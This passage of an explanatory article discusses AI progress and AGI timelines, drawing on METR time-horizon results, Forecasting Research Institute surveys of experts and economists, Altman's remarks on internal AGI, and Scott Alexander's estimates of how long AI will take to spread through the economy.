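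The effect is partly visible in METR's public measurements, which show time horizons growing faster than in the early years. Anyone who follows them can see the acceleration but not its cause. It is also limited to tasks with clear instructions. Models did much worse on METR's tests of open-ended work, and faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster progress on open-ended ones.

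Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses AI to build AI. It told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training, according to Fried. The first system that a company considers AGI might be an internal system rather than a product. A week before the launch, Altman told Time that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Huxiu. If that happened, only OpenAI staff would notice it directly, and everyone else would have to rely on Altman's account.

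### What experts expect

Few experts share Altman's view that AGI will "matter much less" than people think. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, reports how important both groups thought AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

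On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity within fourteen years. Among people who had answered the same question in the summer of 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the general public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Those nine months of progress evidently raised expectations more among people who follow AI for a living than among the general public.

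The panel's forecast for AGI is much later. Its members predicted when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

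Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that the panel will agree on AGI by 2039. The same experts think AI will probably be as important as electricity by 2040. So they expect AI's effects to come before any agreement that AGI has arrived, which is the reverse of a launch followed by a long quiet spell. One reason is that the definition is very strict. A system could transform accountancy, law and programming and still fail to meet it because it did badly in a few other occupations. Another reason is that the question is about agreement, and experts may disagree for years about a system that already meets the definition.

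These dates deserve some scepticism, because the panel has been too cautious about near-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success on METR's tasks. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the progress that the panel expected over eight months had come within three weeks. Its forecasts for 2050 may be wrong as well, although models have advanced fastest on software tasks.

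Economists expect capable AI but little change in economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 47% chance of moderate progress by 2030, with semi-autonomous laboratories and AI that completes five-day programming tasks, and a 14% chance of rapid progress, with AI that could run a business like a competent chief executive. Yet they expected GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official forecasts. Their reasons included slow and uneven diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.

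Even when the economists were asked to assume rapid progress, their median forecast for annual growth up to 2050 was 3.5%, about an eighth of what the GATE model produces by default. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Growth of 3.5% would still make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% in this scenario. AI would be responsible for about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, which people would notice without official statistics.

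A reader of the survey objected that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work, whereas fleets of robots would let firms drop the building layouts, shifts and layers of management designed around people. The history of electric factories supports both the reader and the economists, since the large gains came from rearranging the factory, which took decades. Whether it would take decades again depends on how much of the work AI could do itself, and David Krueger disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about that.

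The blogger Scott Alexander has put numbers on that disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and AI has so far spread faster. An AGI could also do the work of the IT department that installs it. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, though he notes that it has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

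Ten years would be slow enough to satisfy Altman. But Alexander also gives an even chance that, within four years of the first AGI, other systems will be clearly smarter than the best human experts in most fields. Firms might still be working out how to use the first AGI when these far more capable systems arrived, so a lack of visible change in the first few years would be a poor guide to what came next.
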